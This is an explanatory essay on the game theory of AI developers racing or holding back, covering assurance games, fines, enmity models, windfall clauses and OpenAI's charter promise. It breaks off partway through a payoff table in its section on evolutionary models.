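# Policy measures that could change whether AI developers race or hold back

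## When racing is stable, and what a policy can change about it

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compete to build the most capable AI systems. People who study this competition call it an AI race when it drives developers to move faster, or do less safety work, than they would if they could decide together. Governments and the companies themselves have many measures that might slow such a race, such as fines, safety rules, public pledges, joint agreements and inspections. Whether a measure works depends a lot on why the developers are racing. A developer may race because racing is to its advantage whatever its rivals do, or only because it expects them to race.

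These two are hard to tell apart from what company leaders say. On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed the arrival of AI that matches humans at nearly everything. Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the change right, but said it "would require some coordination". Amodei expected such systems sooner than Hassabis did and said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement with them. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining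 competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

At the end Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope for the work to take longer. Either Hassabis or Amodei replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The World Economic Forum's transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, attributes these words to Hassabis, while Digital Watch's summary, *The Day After AGI* (2026), attributes the sentiment to Amodei. In a separate appearance that week, Hassabis spoke with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, who asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. He said, "I think so," according to a passage by Robert Wright reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). By September the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz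 (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Journalists tend to describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. In Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Shakeel Hashim described executives trapped in one, each preferring to slow down but none willing to do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same label in July. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), took the Davos remarks (treating two conversations as one) as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. In their model, a firm keeps developing regardless of its rival when the risk of disaster is low relative to the profits, but when the risk is high it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops, so the firms have a coordination problem.

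The remarks fit both readings, because someone in a true prisoner's dilemma could also sincerely say that a joint slowdown beats a joint race. To tell the readings apart, we would need to know whether a company would stay slow once all its rivals had slowed, or take the lead. Chang came closest to asking this when she asked whether Hassabis would advocate a joint pause, but agreeing to advocate a pause is easier than agreeing to stay in one, and an answer on a stage requires no sacrifice.

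### Prisoner's dilemma and assurance game

Game theory describes a situation like this by its players (here the developers), the choices open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. A payoff covers whatever the player cares about, such as profit, influence or survival. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response, so none would gain by changing its choice alone. "Stable" here means only that the choices form an equilibrium. A stable outcome can still be dreadful for everyone, because improving on it may require two or more players to change their choices together.

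Suppose two developers can each either race, by going at full speed or skipping safety work, or pace, by going no faster than safety work can support. The game has a racing equilibrium if racing is the best response to racing, and a pacing equilibrium if pacing is the best response to pacing. A game can have both equilibria.

Four payoffs settle the matter, and an essay called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* lays them out under their textbook names: the reward for joint pacing, the temptation of racing against a rival that paces, the punishment of joint racing, and the sucker's payoff for pacing against a rival that races. In a prisoner's dilemma they rank in this order:

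temptation > reward > punishment > sucker's payoff

Racing then pays more whatever the rival does (game theorists call such a choice dominant), and the only equilibrium is joint racing, although both players like it less than joint pacing. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, the top two change places:

reward > temptation ≥ punishment > sucker's payoff

The second name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter goes for the stag only if he trusts the others to do the same. Hunting the stag together and catching rabbits separately are both equilibria, but all the hunters prefer the stag.

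So the two games differ only in whether a developer does better under joint pacing or by racing alone. Both fit Axios' description, in which everyone may be safer slowing together but whoever slows alone risks defeat.

### A worked example

The following game uses made-up numbers, not measurements from the AI industry, to illustrate how a policy produces its effects. The first number in each cell is the developer's material payoff and the second is its rival's.

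| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The lone racer's payoff of 5 can be read as a large prize, already reduced to account for the chance of a disaster. On these payoffs alone, the developers are in an assurance game. If its rival paces, a developer gets 6 by pacing and 5 by racing. If its rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing.

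Now add two things. Developers may care about their position against the rival as well as about their own results. Let each value its own payoff minus ρ (the Greek letter rho) times the rival's payoff. At ρ = 0 the rival's fortunes are a matter of indifference. At ρ = 0.5, a gain of 2 for the rival hurts as much as a loss of 1 at home. Second, let a regulator charge every racer a fine *s*. The fine lowers the racer's own payoff and nothing else, so a developer takes no pleasure in seeing its rival pay. What a developer gets from each combination is now:

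| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 6 − 6ρ | −5ρ |
| **Developer races** | 5 − *s* | 2 − 2ρ − *s* |

A pacing equilibrium exists when pacing is at least as good as racing against a rival that paces. That requires 6 − 6ρ ≥ 5 − *s*, or

*s* ≥ 6ρ − 1.

A racing equilibrium exists as long as racing is at least as good as pacing against a rival that races, which requires 2 − 2ρ − *s* ≥ −5ρ. It therefore disappears once

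*s* > 2 + 3ρ.

For any ρ below 1, there is a gap of width 3 − 3ρ between these two boundaries, and both equilibria exist inside it. The table gives the fines that produce each of the three regions.

| Weight on the rival's payoff (ρ) | Only racing | Racing and pacing both possible | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at no fine | 0 to 2 | above 2 |
| 0.1 | at no fine | 0 to 2.3 | above 2.3 |
| 0.5 | below 2 | 2 to 3.5 | above 3.5 |
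| 0.8 | below 3.8 | 3.8 to 4.4 | above 4.4 |

In the row for ρ = 0.5, a developer that faces no fine gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing if its rival paces, and −2.5 by pacing and 1 by racing if its rival races. Racing gives the higher payoff in both cases, but both developers do better if both pace (3 each) than if both race (1 each), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The material payoffs are still those of an assurance game. Concern about relative standing alone turns it into a dilemma, and does so at any ρ between 1/6 and 1. Once the fine reaches 2, pacing is a best response to pacing. Racing remains a best response to racing until the fine passes 3.5, and above that a developer paces even if its rival races.

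When ρ is above 1 and there is no fine, both developers prefer a joint race to joint pacing, because each cares more about holding the other back than about its own results. Game theorists call this deadlock, and in it neither developer would want an agreement to pace.

In the example, two developers choose once, simultaneously, between two speeds. Real developers watch each other and can change course, so the threat of a future race can sustain a pacing agreement even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. But the three regions do not depend on the example's crude set-up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three in a model where two firms adjust their speed continuously.

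### What each developer expects of the other

In the coexistence region, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, the outcome depends on what each developer expects its rival to do, as well as on the payoffs. Suppose ρ = 0 and there is no fine, and let *p* be the probability a developer assigns to its rival pacing. Pacing yields 6 if the rival paces and 0 if it races, an average of 6*p*. Racing yields 5 if the rival paces and 2 if it races, an average of 2 + 3*p*. Pacing is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 2/3.

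That is a lot of trust to require in a game where both sides would rather pace. A developer that sees, say, a 60 per cent chance of its rival holding back still races. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets 2 when it could have had 6, and each has its doubts about the other confirmed.

A fear-of-missing-out race is a racing equilibrium inside the coexistence region. Each developer races only because it expects the other to race, though both would prefer joint restraint. A race in a prisoner's dilemma looks the same to an observer, since the developers make the same choices and may voice the same regrets. But if each developer became certain that the other would pace, the fear-of-missing-out race would end, while the race in a prisoner's dilemma would continue.

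For any ρ below 1 the chance that a developer must give its rival of pacing works out at

*p* ≥ (2 + 3ρ − *s*) / (3 − 3ρ).

A fine of 1 at ρ = 0 lowers the necessary trust from 2/3 to 1/3. Both equilibria exist with or without the fine, but the fine may well decide which one occurs. A little rivalry raises the necessary trust. With ρ = 0.1 and no fine, joint pacing is still an equilibrium, but a developer must be about 85 per cent sure that its rival will pace before it will do the same. The equilibria are the same as at ρ = 0, but in practice a race is far more likely.

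### Which game the developers are in

The essay against the prisoner's-dilemma label uses the risk of disaster to locate the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds alone, it has a chance *q* of losing control of the system and getting −*D*, and otherwise it gets *W*. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is more than the 0 from joint restraint only when *q* is smaller than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Below that value the sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they are in a stag hunt. The switch comes at a risk of 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50 per cent if the two are equal in size.

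The essay answers commentators who think no such agreement could hold. One of them, Hunter Ash, argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", because a side that stops and then loses has no way to strike back. By the essay's arithmetic, this is true only for someone who values victory at least as highly as they fear catastrophe. The fear of losing does not enter the formula, because the formula compares joint restraint with building alone, and the player does not lose to a rival in either case.

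The fear of losing still matters, though, because it means each side needs more confidence that the other will hold back before it will do the same. Suppose *W* is 1, *D* is 9, the risk is 20 per cent and, as the essay assumes, two builders are equally likely to get there first. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side needs to see at least a 44 per cent chance that the other will hold back. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to see about a 62 per cent chance. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, so Ash's worry does not show that restraint is unstable, but it is a fair reason to doubt that the parties would reach it.

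The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and that Hassabis has called it probably not negligible. It concludes that, given these leaders' own views, cooperation with China should be possible in the game-theoretic sense. These estimates alone don't establish that, because a 10 per cent risk puts a leader in the stag hunt only if he thinks disaster is at least nine times as bad as victory is good, and nobody has published that ratio. One reader objected that winning might be worth far more to a particular person, who could hope that superintelligence would save him from ageing and death. On the Chinese side, the essay cites little more than a mention of loss-of-control risks in a speech by Xi Jinping.

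Whether racing is stable also depends on whose system can cause a disaster. The essay assumes that only the winner's can. A side that holds back while its rival builds is then no safer, so racing remains an equilibrium at any risk short of certainty. In the discussion under the essay, the author grants that this changes if a loser's system can also run out of control. Each additional builder then adds danger, and if the risk is high enough, the only equilibrium is for all sides to hold back.

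The two developers may also differ from each other. Suppose one developer in the worked example has ρ = 0, the other has ρ = 0.5, and there is no fine. The rivalrous developer races whatever the other does. The other would prefer to pace if it could trust its partner to do the same, but against this partner it gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing, so it races too. One developer with a dominant reason to race is therefore enough to make joint racing the only equilibrium. Amodei described a roughly similar situation at Davos. He believed that he and Hassabis could come to terms, and that the obstacle was a third party he did not expect to bind. His remarks leave open whether China's developers would race regardless or are wondering whether the Americans would.

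### What a policy can change

Where racing is the only equilibrium, a policy has to make mutual pacing an equilibrium before anything else can help. At ρ = 0.5, a fine of 2 is enough, as is reducing ρ to 1/6 with no fine. A policy that falls short of this has no benefit. With a fine of 1, a developer that is certain its rival will pace still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pacing, so both race as before and each ends up 1 worse off. Reassurance fails for the same reason. A hotline, an exchange of visits or a sincere joint statement can persuade each developer that the other means to pace, but each will then race to take advantage of the other's restraint.

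However, reaching the boundary is not enough to get developers to pace. At ρ = 0.5 and a fine of exactly 2, a developer paces only if it is certain that its rival will. The probability it must assign to its rival pacing falls to one half at a fine of 2.75 and to one third at 3. A legislator who set the fine at 2 because pacing becomes an equilibrium there would probably see no change in behaviour, and might wrongly conclude that fines do not work.

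A policy can also remove the racing equilibrium, which in the same row takes a fine above 3.5. A developer then paces even if it is sure that its rival will race, so nobody needs to build trust or verify anything beyond the racing that triggers the fine. This is the most dependable result, but it requires the largest fine. It also requires a regulator that can find and penalize both developers, which may exist for two companies in one country but does not exist for two states.

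Inside the coexistence region, a policy can take the less demanding course of changing which equilibrium the developers play. Reassurance can do this, and so can a fine too small to rule out racing. Even a temporary measure can have a lasting effect. Suppose that ρ = 0.5 and that a regulator sets the fine at 4 for a while, so that both developers pace, and later lowers it to 2.5. Joint racing is possible again, but each developer has now seen the other hold back, and will keep pacing if it puts the chance that the other will too at two thirds or more. If the regulator had lowered the fine to 1, both would have gone straight back to racing, whatever they had learned about each other. False reports can also have lasting effects in this region. If a developer is wrongly reported to have started racing, the race this sets off may continue after the report is corrected, because by then both developers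 really are racing.

Fines and rivalry affect the two boundaries differently. Raising the fine by one unit brings a developer one unit closer to both. Reducing rivalry, ρ, lowers the fine needed to make pacing possible by six times the reduction, but lowers the fine needed to make racing impossible by only three times. Reducing rivalry therefore does more to make pacing possible than to rule out racing. It cannot rule out racing without a fine, because the fine needed is 2 even when ρ is zero. Combining the two measures can rule out racing when neither does so alone. Both equilibria remain at ρ = 0.5 with a fine of 2.5, and at ρ = 0.1 with no fine, but only pacing remains at ρ = 0.1 with a fine of 2.5.

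## Models of rivalry: lowering the reward for beating a competitor

In the worked example, a single number, ρ, represented a developer's concern about its rival, and reducing it from 0.5 to 1/6 made a pacing equilibrium possible. Real measures act on ρ indirectly, by changing what the loser of a race gets or how much of the market a small lead brings in. How much such a change improves safety depends on how close the race is and on which developer's reward changes.

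### Enmity between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built one of the earliest formal models of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), which was published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

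In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working system is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

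Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and it then gets about *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, when *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety only as far as Δ/*e* without provoking the runner-up, so its safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*, as the paper finds. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 at *e* = 1, so the chance of a disaster is 80 per cent. At *e* = 0.5 its safety is 0.4, and at *e* = 0.2 or less it takes every precaution.

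In this model, unlike the worked example, every reduction in enmity makes the leader safer until it reaches full safety. The benefit is smallest in the closest races. If the leader is only 0.02 ahead, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises its safety from 0.02 to 0.04, and full safety requires an enmity of 0.02 or less. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions at any enmity above zero. But averaged over all possible leads, the same halving cuts the risk of disaster with two teams from 42 per cent to 23 per cent, if each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

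The *e* in Δ/*e* is the runner-up's enmity, because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. A leader that stops resenting its rival therefore gains no room for precautions if the rival still resents the leader.

Δ/*e* is also the best case. Any safety level between Δ and Δ/*e* can be an equilibrium, because a leader that expects the runner-up to skimp badly on safety has to skimp too to stay ahead. The lower levels are rather implausible, since the runner-up must cut its safety to a point where winning would do it no good, and Armstrong and colleagues use the highest. Still, lowering enmity raises only the top of the range and leaves the bottom at Δ, much as lowering ρ in the worked example made pacing possible without ruling out a race.

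Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Some of these measures change how a team feels about losing, and others change what it actually loses. The model treats both kinds the same way, but policymakers need to distinguish them because a contract can change what the losing team gets much more easily than how it feels about losing.

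### Relative gains between states

Political scientists had argued over the same quantity long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1988 Joseph Grieco claimed that states, having no authority above them to keep them safe, worry that a partner will gain more from a deal than they do. They may then turn down a deal that would make them much better off. He wrote a state's utility as

*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

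where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Dividing by 1 + *k* turns this into the worked example's form, one's own payoff minus ρ times the rival's, with ρ = *k*/(1 + *k*). The assurance game in the worked example therefore becomes a prisoner's dilemma once *k* exceeds one fifth. However large *k* is, ρ stays below 1, so two states of Grieco's kind would always prefer joint pacing to a joint race in that game. They may be unable to keep an agreement, but they would both want one.

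Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco's formula is more lenient than his verbal rule. Suppose a deal gives a state 25 and its partner 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gains more. Under the formula, with *k* at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout also complained that Grieco left out what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally profits more from it. A government that takes the risk of an AI disaster seriously is in a similar position. It should compare an unequal agreement with the race it would otherwise be in, which may be worse than gaining less than its rival.

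*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) accepts that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but argues that it matters much less if the game is not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still with more than two competitors. In the worked example, a ρ of just over 1/6 was enough to spoil an assurance game, but only because that game was already close to a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5 for racing alone and 6 for joint pacing. If a greater risk of disaster cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2, joint pacing would remain an equilibrium up to a ρ of 2/3. A modest rivalry is therefore dangerous mainly where the payoff from racing alone is close to the payoff from joint restraint.

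A state may be more willing to accept a deal that gives its partner more if the deal leaves other states out. Suppose a deal gives one state 1 and its partner 2. If there are no other states, the first state values the deal at 1 − 2ρ and refuses it when ρ is above one half. If there is a third state that gets nothing, and each state compares itself with the average of the others, that average is 1 instead of 2. The first state then values the deal at 1 − ρ and accepts it at any ρ below 1.

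Having more rivals may not weaken the incentive to race in AI. If one developer pulls ahead of all the others by the same amount, its advantage over the average rival is the same with ten rivals as with one, so the condition for a pacing equilibrium in the worked example would not change. Snidal allowed that relative gains can matter when a few states are the most central, which fairly describes a race between the United States and China.

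In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Robert Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. He thought Powell's model was constructive but incomplete. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Powell had traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier writers had assumed it was a fixed preference.

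Powell's view is the more hopeful one for policy. If a government cares about relative position because a rival could turn its lead into military power, then limiting what anyone can do with a lead should lower ρ. Such limits won't help if the government simply wants to be first. Similarly, a chief executive may fear coming second because the market leaves the runner-up with nothing, or may just hate to lose. Changing the market would affect only the first motive.

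### How far two firms push a dangerous technology

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once and cannot stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* lets firms stop and examines how far the technology gets before they do. Two firms advance at the same constant speed, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again, so a firm's technology level is the time it has spent in the race. At every moment, each firm earns a profit that rises with its own level and falls with its rival's.

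While either firm is still advancing the frontier, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives, depends on the more advanced firm's level and never falls as that level rises. Once both firms have stopped, a disaster can no longer occur, and each keeps earning from what it has built. In the basic version of the model, each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

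The upper bound is the level of technology at which a firm would stop if it were tied with its rival and mistakenly believed that the rival was about to stop. A little more progress would raise this firm's future profits by some percentage but also expose them to the hazard, so it continues until the hazard is as large as the percentage gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology does not pass this level in any equilibrium. Beyond it, a firm whose rival has stopped wants to stop too. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will follow at once, and both prefer that to continuing.

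This depends on the stop being permanent and visible. A real developer can resume work after a pause, so its rivals have less reason to stop too. If they are slow to detect the stop, endless racing can become an equilibrium again.

The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist. They assume that a firm's proportional gain from further progress is no smaller when its rival is more advanced, so the last firm still advancing has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist does.

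Their score contest represents rivalry with a single number, the contest weight γ. A firm at level *x* facing a rival at level *y* earns a prize proportional to e^(β*x*), multiplied by its market share, e^(γ*x*)/(e^(γ*x*) + e^(γ*y*)). (Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) β measures how fast better technology raises profits by itself, and γ measures how strongly a lead raises market share. At γ = 0, each firm has half the market whatever its level. The hazard at level *x* is λ₀e^(κ*x*), so it starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially with *x* at rate κ.

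When the firms are level, a small advance raises a firm's profit at the rate β + γ/2. Setting this equal to the hazard gives

upper bound = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀).

If the rival is stuck at zero, the gain from progress at level *x* is only β + γ/(e^(γ*x*) + 1). The lower bound is the level at which the hazard reaches this value. The table applies both formulas to one of the paper's illustrative settings (β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2) and shows the chance of a disaster by the time the technology reaches each bound.

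| Contest weight (γ) | Lower bound | Disaster by then | Upper bound | Disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 36% | 4.7 | 94% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 44% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% | 1.0 | 22% |

These numbers don't describe an actual industry, but the pattern is instructive. The upper bound falls steadily as rivalry weakens. The lower bound moves much less, and not always in the same direction, because the monopolist has almost nobody left to beat. At γ = 2 it holds 96 per cent of the market by the time it reaches 1.6, so the remaining share is hardly worth risking a disaster. At γ = 1 it holds 87 per cent at 1.9, and the larger remaining share gives it a reason to continue slightly longer. The monopolist stops mainly because of the balance between β and the hazard, neither of which depends on rivalry.

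Because the two ranges overlap, the bounds alone do not prove that cutting γ from 2 to 1 slows either firm down. Fudenberg and Koh compute one equilibrium, in which one firm has the role of stopping first. Both firms continue to the upper bound unless γ is above roughly 1.8, in which case they stop at different times before reaching it. In this equilibrium, cutting γ from 1 to 0 therefore makes both firms stop at a technology level of 1.0 instead of 3.5.

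Two firms that moved in step and could bind each other would stop at 1.0 at every γ in the table. Moving together leaves their market shares at one half each, so only β is a real gain to the pair. The γ/2 that pushes each firm further is profit taken from the other. Everything above 1.0 is therefore due to rivalry. Measures against rivalry will not reduce the remaining 22 per cent risk, which each firm takes for its own profit. Reducing it would take a smaller β, or firms that see a greater hazard. A society that cares about more than the two firms' profits would presumably want them to stop even earlier.

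### Windfall clauses

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The winner donates a share *w* of the prize to good causes. Firms may value those causes less than their own income, so a second number, *d*, measures how bad they consider a donation compared with a disaster. At *d* = 0, they value donating the money as highly as keeping it.

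The clause makes success worth 1 − *wd* to the winner, and it narrows the gap between winning and losing to (1 − *w*)*e*. The firms then behave as if enmity were

*e* × (1 − *w*)/(1 − *wd*),

which is lower than *e* whenever *d* is below 1. Take the leader that is 0.2 ahead at *e* = 0.5, and let *d* be 0.3. Without a clause its safety is 0.4, and so is its expected payoff. If both firms pledge half the prize, effective enmity falls to about 0.29 and the leader's safety rises to 0.68. Its expected payoff rises as well, to 0.58, because the prize is now much likelier to survive. A pledge of 68 per cent brings full safety and a payoff of about 0.80. Anything beyond that only costs the leader money.

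Bova and colleagues conclude that firms often gain by joining, and that they gain more when the race is more dangerous. In the example, the leader would agree to some clause even if it considered donations 71 per cent as bad as a disaster. But a leader so far ahead that it already takes every precaution would pay without getting any extra safety, so the strongest firm may refuse. A single refusal would stop the clause from taking effect, because Bova and colleagues encourage firms to sign by making it apply only if every competitor has joined.

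Bova and colleagues call the clause highly credible, since a firm that learns during the race where it stands rarely wants to go back to having no clause. That argument doesn't cover what happens after the race. A firm that has won safely holds a prize worth 1 if it keeps everything and 1 − *wd* if it pays. It has already benefited from the extra safety, so it gains by breaking its promise whenever *d* is above zero. Following O'Keefe and colleagues, they acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts. If the runner-up foresees this, its enmity never falls and the clause makes nobody safer. Foundations, trustees or governments would have to hold the claim in a form that the winner cannot undo. The claim would also have to be on something that can be handed over, which includes money but mostly excludes military advantage.

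The model leaves out the clause's harm to innovation because it treats each firm's capability as fixed, so a smaller prize discourages nobody. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a windfall is very unlikely, so firms give up little expected revenue by pledging it. That is reasonable for a firm that makes most of its money in ordinary ways, but less so for companies whose investors are paying for the chance of a windfall, which have the most reason to race.

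OpenAI had something close to a windfall clause. It capped investors' profits, and its controlling nonprofit had a right to everything above the cap. The company's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the change. The nonprofit instead received 26 per cent of the company and a warrant of unspecified value to acquire more shares, according to an earlier comparison by the campaign. The cap did little for a rival that lost, because it bound only OpenAI and the surplus would have gone to OpenAI's own nonprofit. But its removal shows that such a promise can end before the windfall arrives, without any breach, if it is renegotiated with the authorities' consent.

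### Stakes in a rival and access for the runner-up

A payment to the rival makes losing less painful as well as making winning less attractive, whereas a donation does only the latter. Suppose losing is worth nothing (*e* = 1) and each of two firms gives the other a stake *h* in its earnings. The winner keeps 1 − *h* and the loser gets *h*, so effective enmity is (1 − 2*h*)/(1 − *h*). With a lead of 0.2, stakes of one third double the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and stakes of about 44 per cent bring full safety. At full safety, the leader's expected income rises from 0.2 to 0.56, because it gives up nearly half of the prize but avoids the disaster that would otherwise most likely have destroyed all of it.

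Shares are more credible than a pledge because the rival owns them before anyone has won and can defend them under ordinary company law. No such law exists between two states. Companies in the same country are more likely to face objections from competition authorities, since firms that own large parts of each other also have less reason to compete on price.

Pooling all profits removes the motive to beat a rival, but it also weakens the motive to innovate. If the two firms in the score contest pool all their profits and split them equally, a firm that is level with its rival and advances a little gains at a rate of only β/2. It gains nothing from winning market share, because that share comes out of the pooled profits, and half the value of its better technology goes to the rival. With the numbers used above, β/2 is 0.15, which is below the starting hazard of 0.2, so neither firm gains from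 a small first step, although both would gain by advancing together to 1.0. Partial pooling, or a split that still rewards each firm for its own technology, would discourage innovation less. Weaker rivalry can also weaken agreements that depend on the threat of a renewed race, because it makes that threat less frightening.

Guaranteed access would let the runner-up use the winner's system on terms fixed in advance. This raises the runner-up's payoff without necessarily taking much from the winner, because serving one more user of a finished system costs little. If access gives the runner-up 80 per cent of what it would have gained by winning, enmity falls from 1 to 0.2, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes full precautions. But 80 per cent is a lot to promise. The winner's profits would suffer if the runner-up used the system to compete for the same customers, and a firm that is sure of access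 has less reason to pay for its own research.

A winner that promises to share access to its AI system still controls that system. It can raise the price, offer a weaker version or cut the runner-up off, and the runner-up has to decide how much safety to give up before it knows whether the winner will do any of these things. A copy held by a third party would make the promise more believable, but it would also give thieves another place to steal a dangerous system from.

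### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but its example of a possible trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed.

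This promise commits a developer that has fallen behind to act as if its enmity towards a suitable winner were zero. Unlike a windfall clause, it doesn't change the prize. It applies to the right team, because the leader's safety depends on the runner-up's enmity. Suppose three teams each have an enmity of 1, and the leader is 0.05 ahead of the second team and 0.2 ahead of the third. The leader's safety is 0.05. If the second team is known to stop, the leader's safety rises to 0.2, because only the third team is still competing with it. If there were no third team either, the leader could take every precaution.

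All of this requires the leader to believe the promise, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is, and would have strong commercial reasons to judge that the rival falls short. The clause has some legal backing, because the agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed OpenAI's restructuring require it to adopt the charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. But in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to confirm that it stood by the commitment and to describe any preparations for honouring it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, but doesn't promise to keep them unchanged.

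The clause does little to discourage innovation as long as OpenAI expects to lead, since it takes effect only if another project gets close to completion first. Investors who took it seriously would have to allow for the possibility that the company might abandon its main product just before completing it. The clause also gives OpenAI's rivals a reason to hurry, because a project that gets close enough to trigger it loses a competitor and gains that competitor's help. But they also have a reason to be careful, since only a safety-conscious project qualifies.

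## Evolutionary models: safety rules, penalties and rewards

Windfall clauses, shared stakes and promises to assist change what a developer gains by beating its rival. A government can instead regulate the developer's conduct by setting a safety floor, a legal minimum of safety work backed by a penalty. Since 2019, The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues have used evolutionary game theory to study when such rules help and whether rewards or voluntary promises would work better.

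Evolutionary game theory follows a population of players who each have a strategy. Strategies that earn more spread because other players copy them, so players don't have to work out their best responses as they do in ordinary game theory. In Han's models, a player compares its earnings with those of a randomly chosen player, and is more likely to copy that player's strategy the more that player earns. At one typical setting, it copies someone who earns 10 more about 73 per cent of the time, and someone who earns 10 less about 27 per cent of the time. Players also occasionally switch strategy at random, so no strategy disappears for good. The models then give the share of time that the population spends on each strategy.

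### A race in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two teams. A safe team pays a cost *c* in every round and finishes in *W* rounds. An unsafe team pays nothing and works *s* times as fast, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. In every round the teams share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish the race gets a prize *B*, which the teams split if they finish together.

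An unsafe team runs two risks. In each round someone may find out that it is skipping precautions, and it then earns nothing from the market in that round. It may also suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a disaster is *p* for a team that never takes precautions, and half that for a team that skips them half the time. (Here *s* stands for speed, not for a fine or a safety level, and *p* for the risk of disaster, not for trust in the rival.)

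Some teams are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they take precautions in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. In most of the examples, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *B* is 10,000, *s* is 1.5 and the population has 100 players. A short race has 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than teams earn from the market. A long race has a million rounds, so the prize adds only 0.01 per round.

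### Where a short race needs a safety floor

Since the prize dominates a short race, *b* and *c* hardly matter. Leaving them out, and counting in units of *B*/*W*, a team's average payoff per round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
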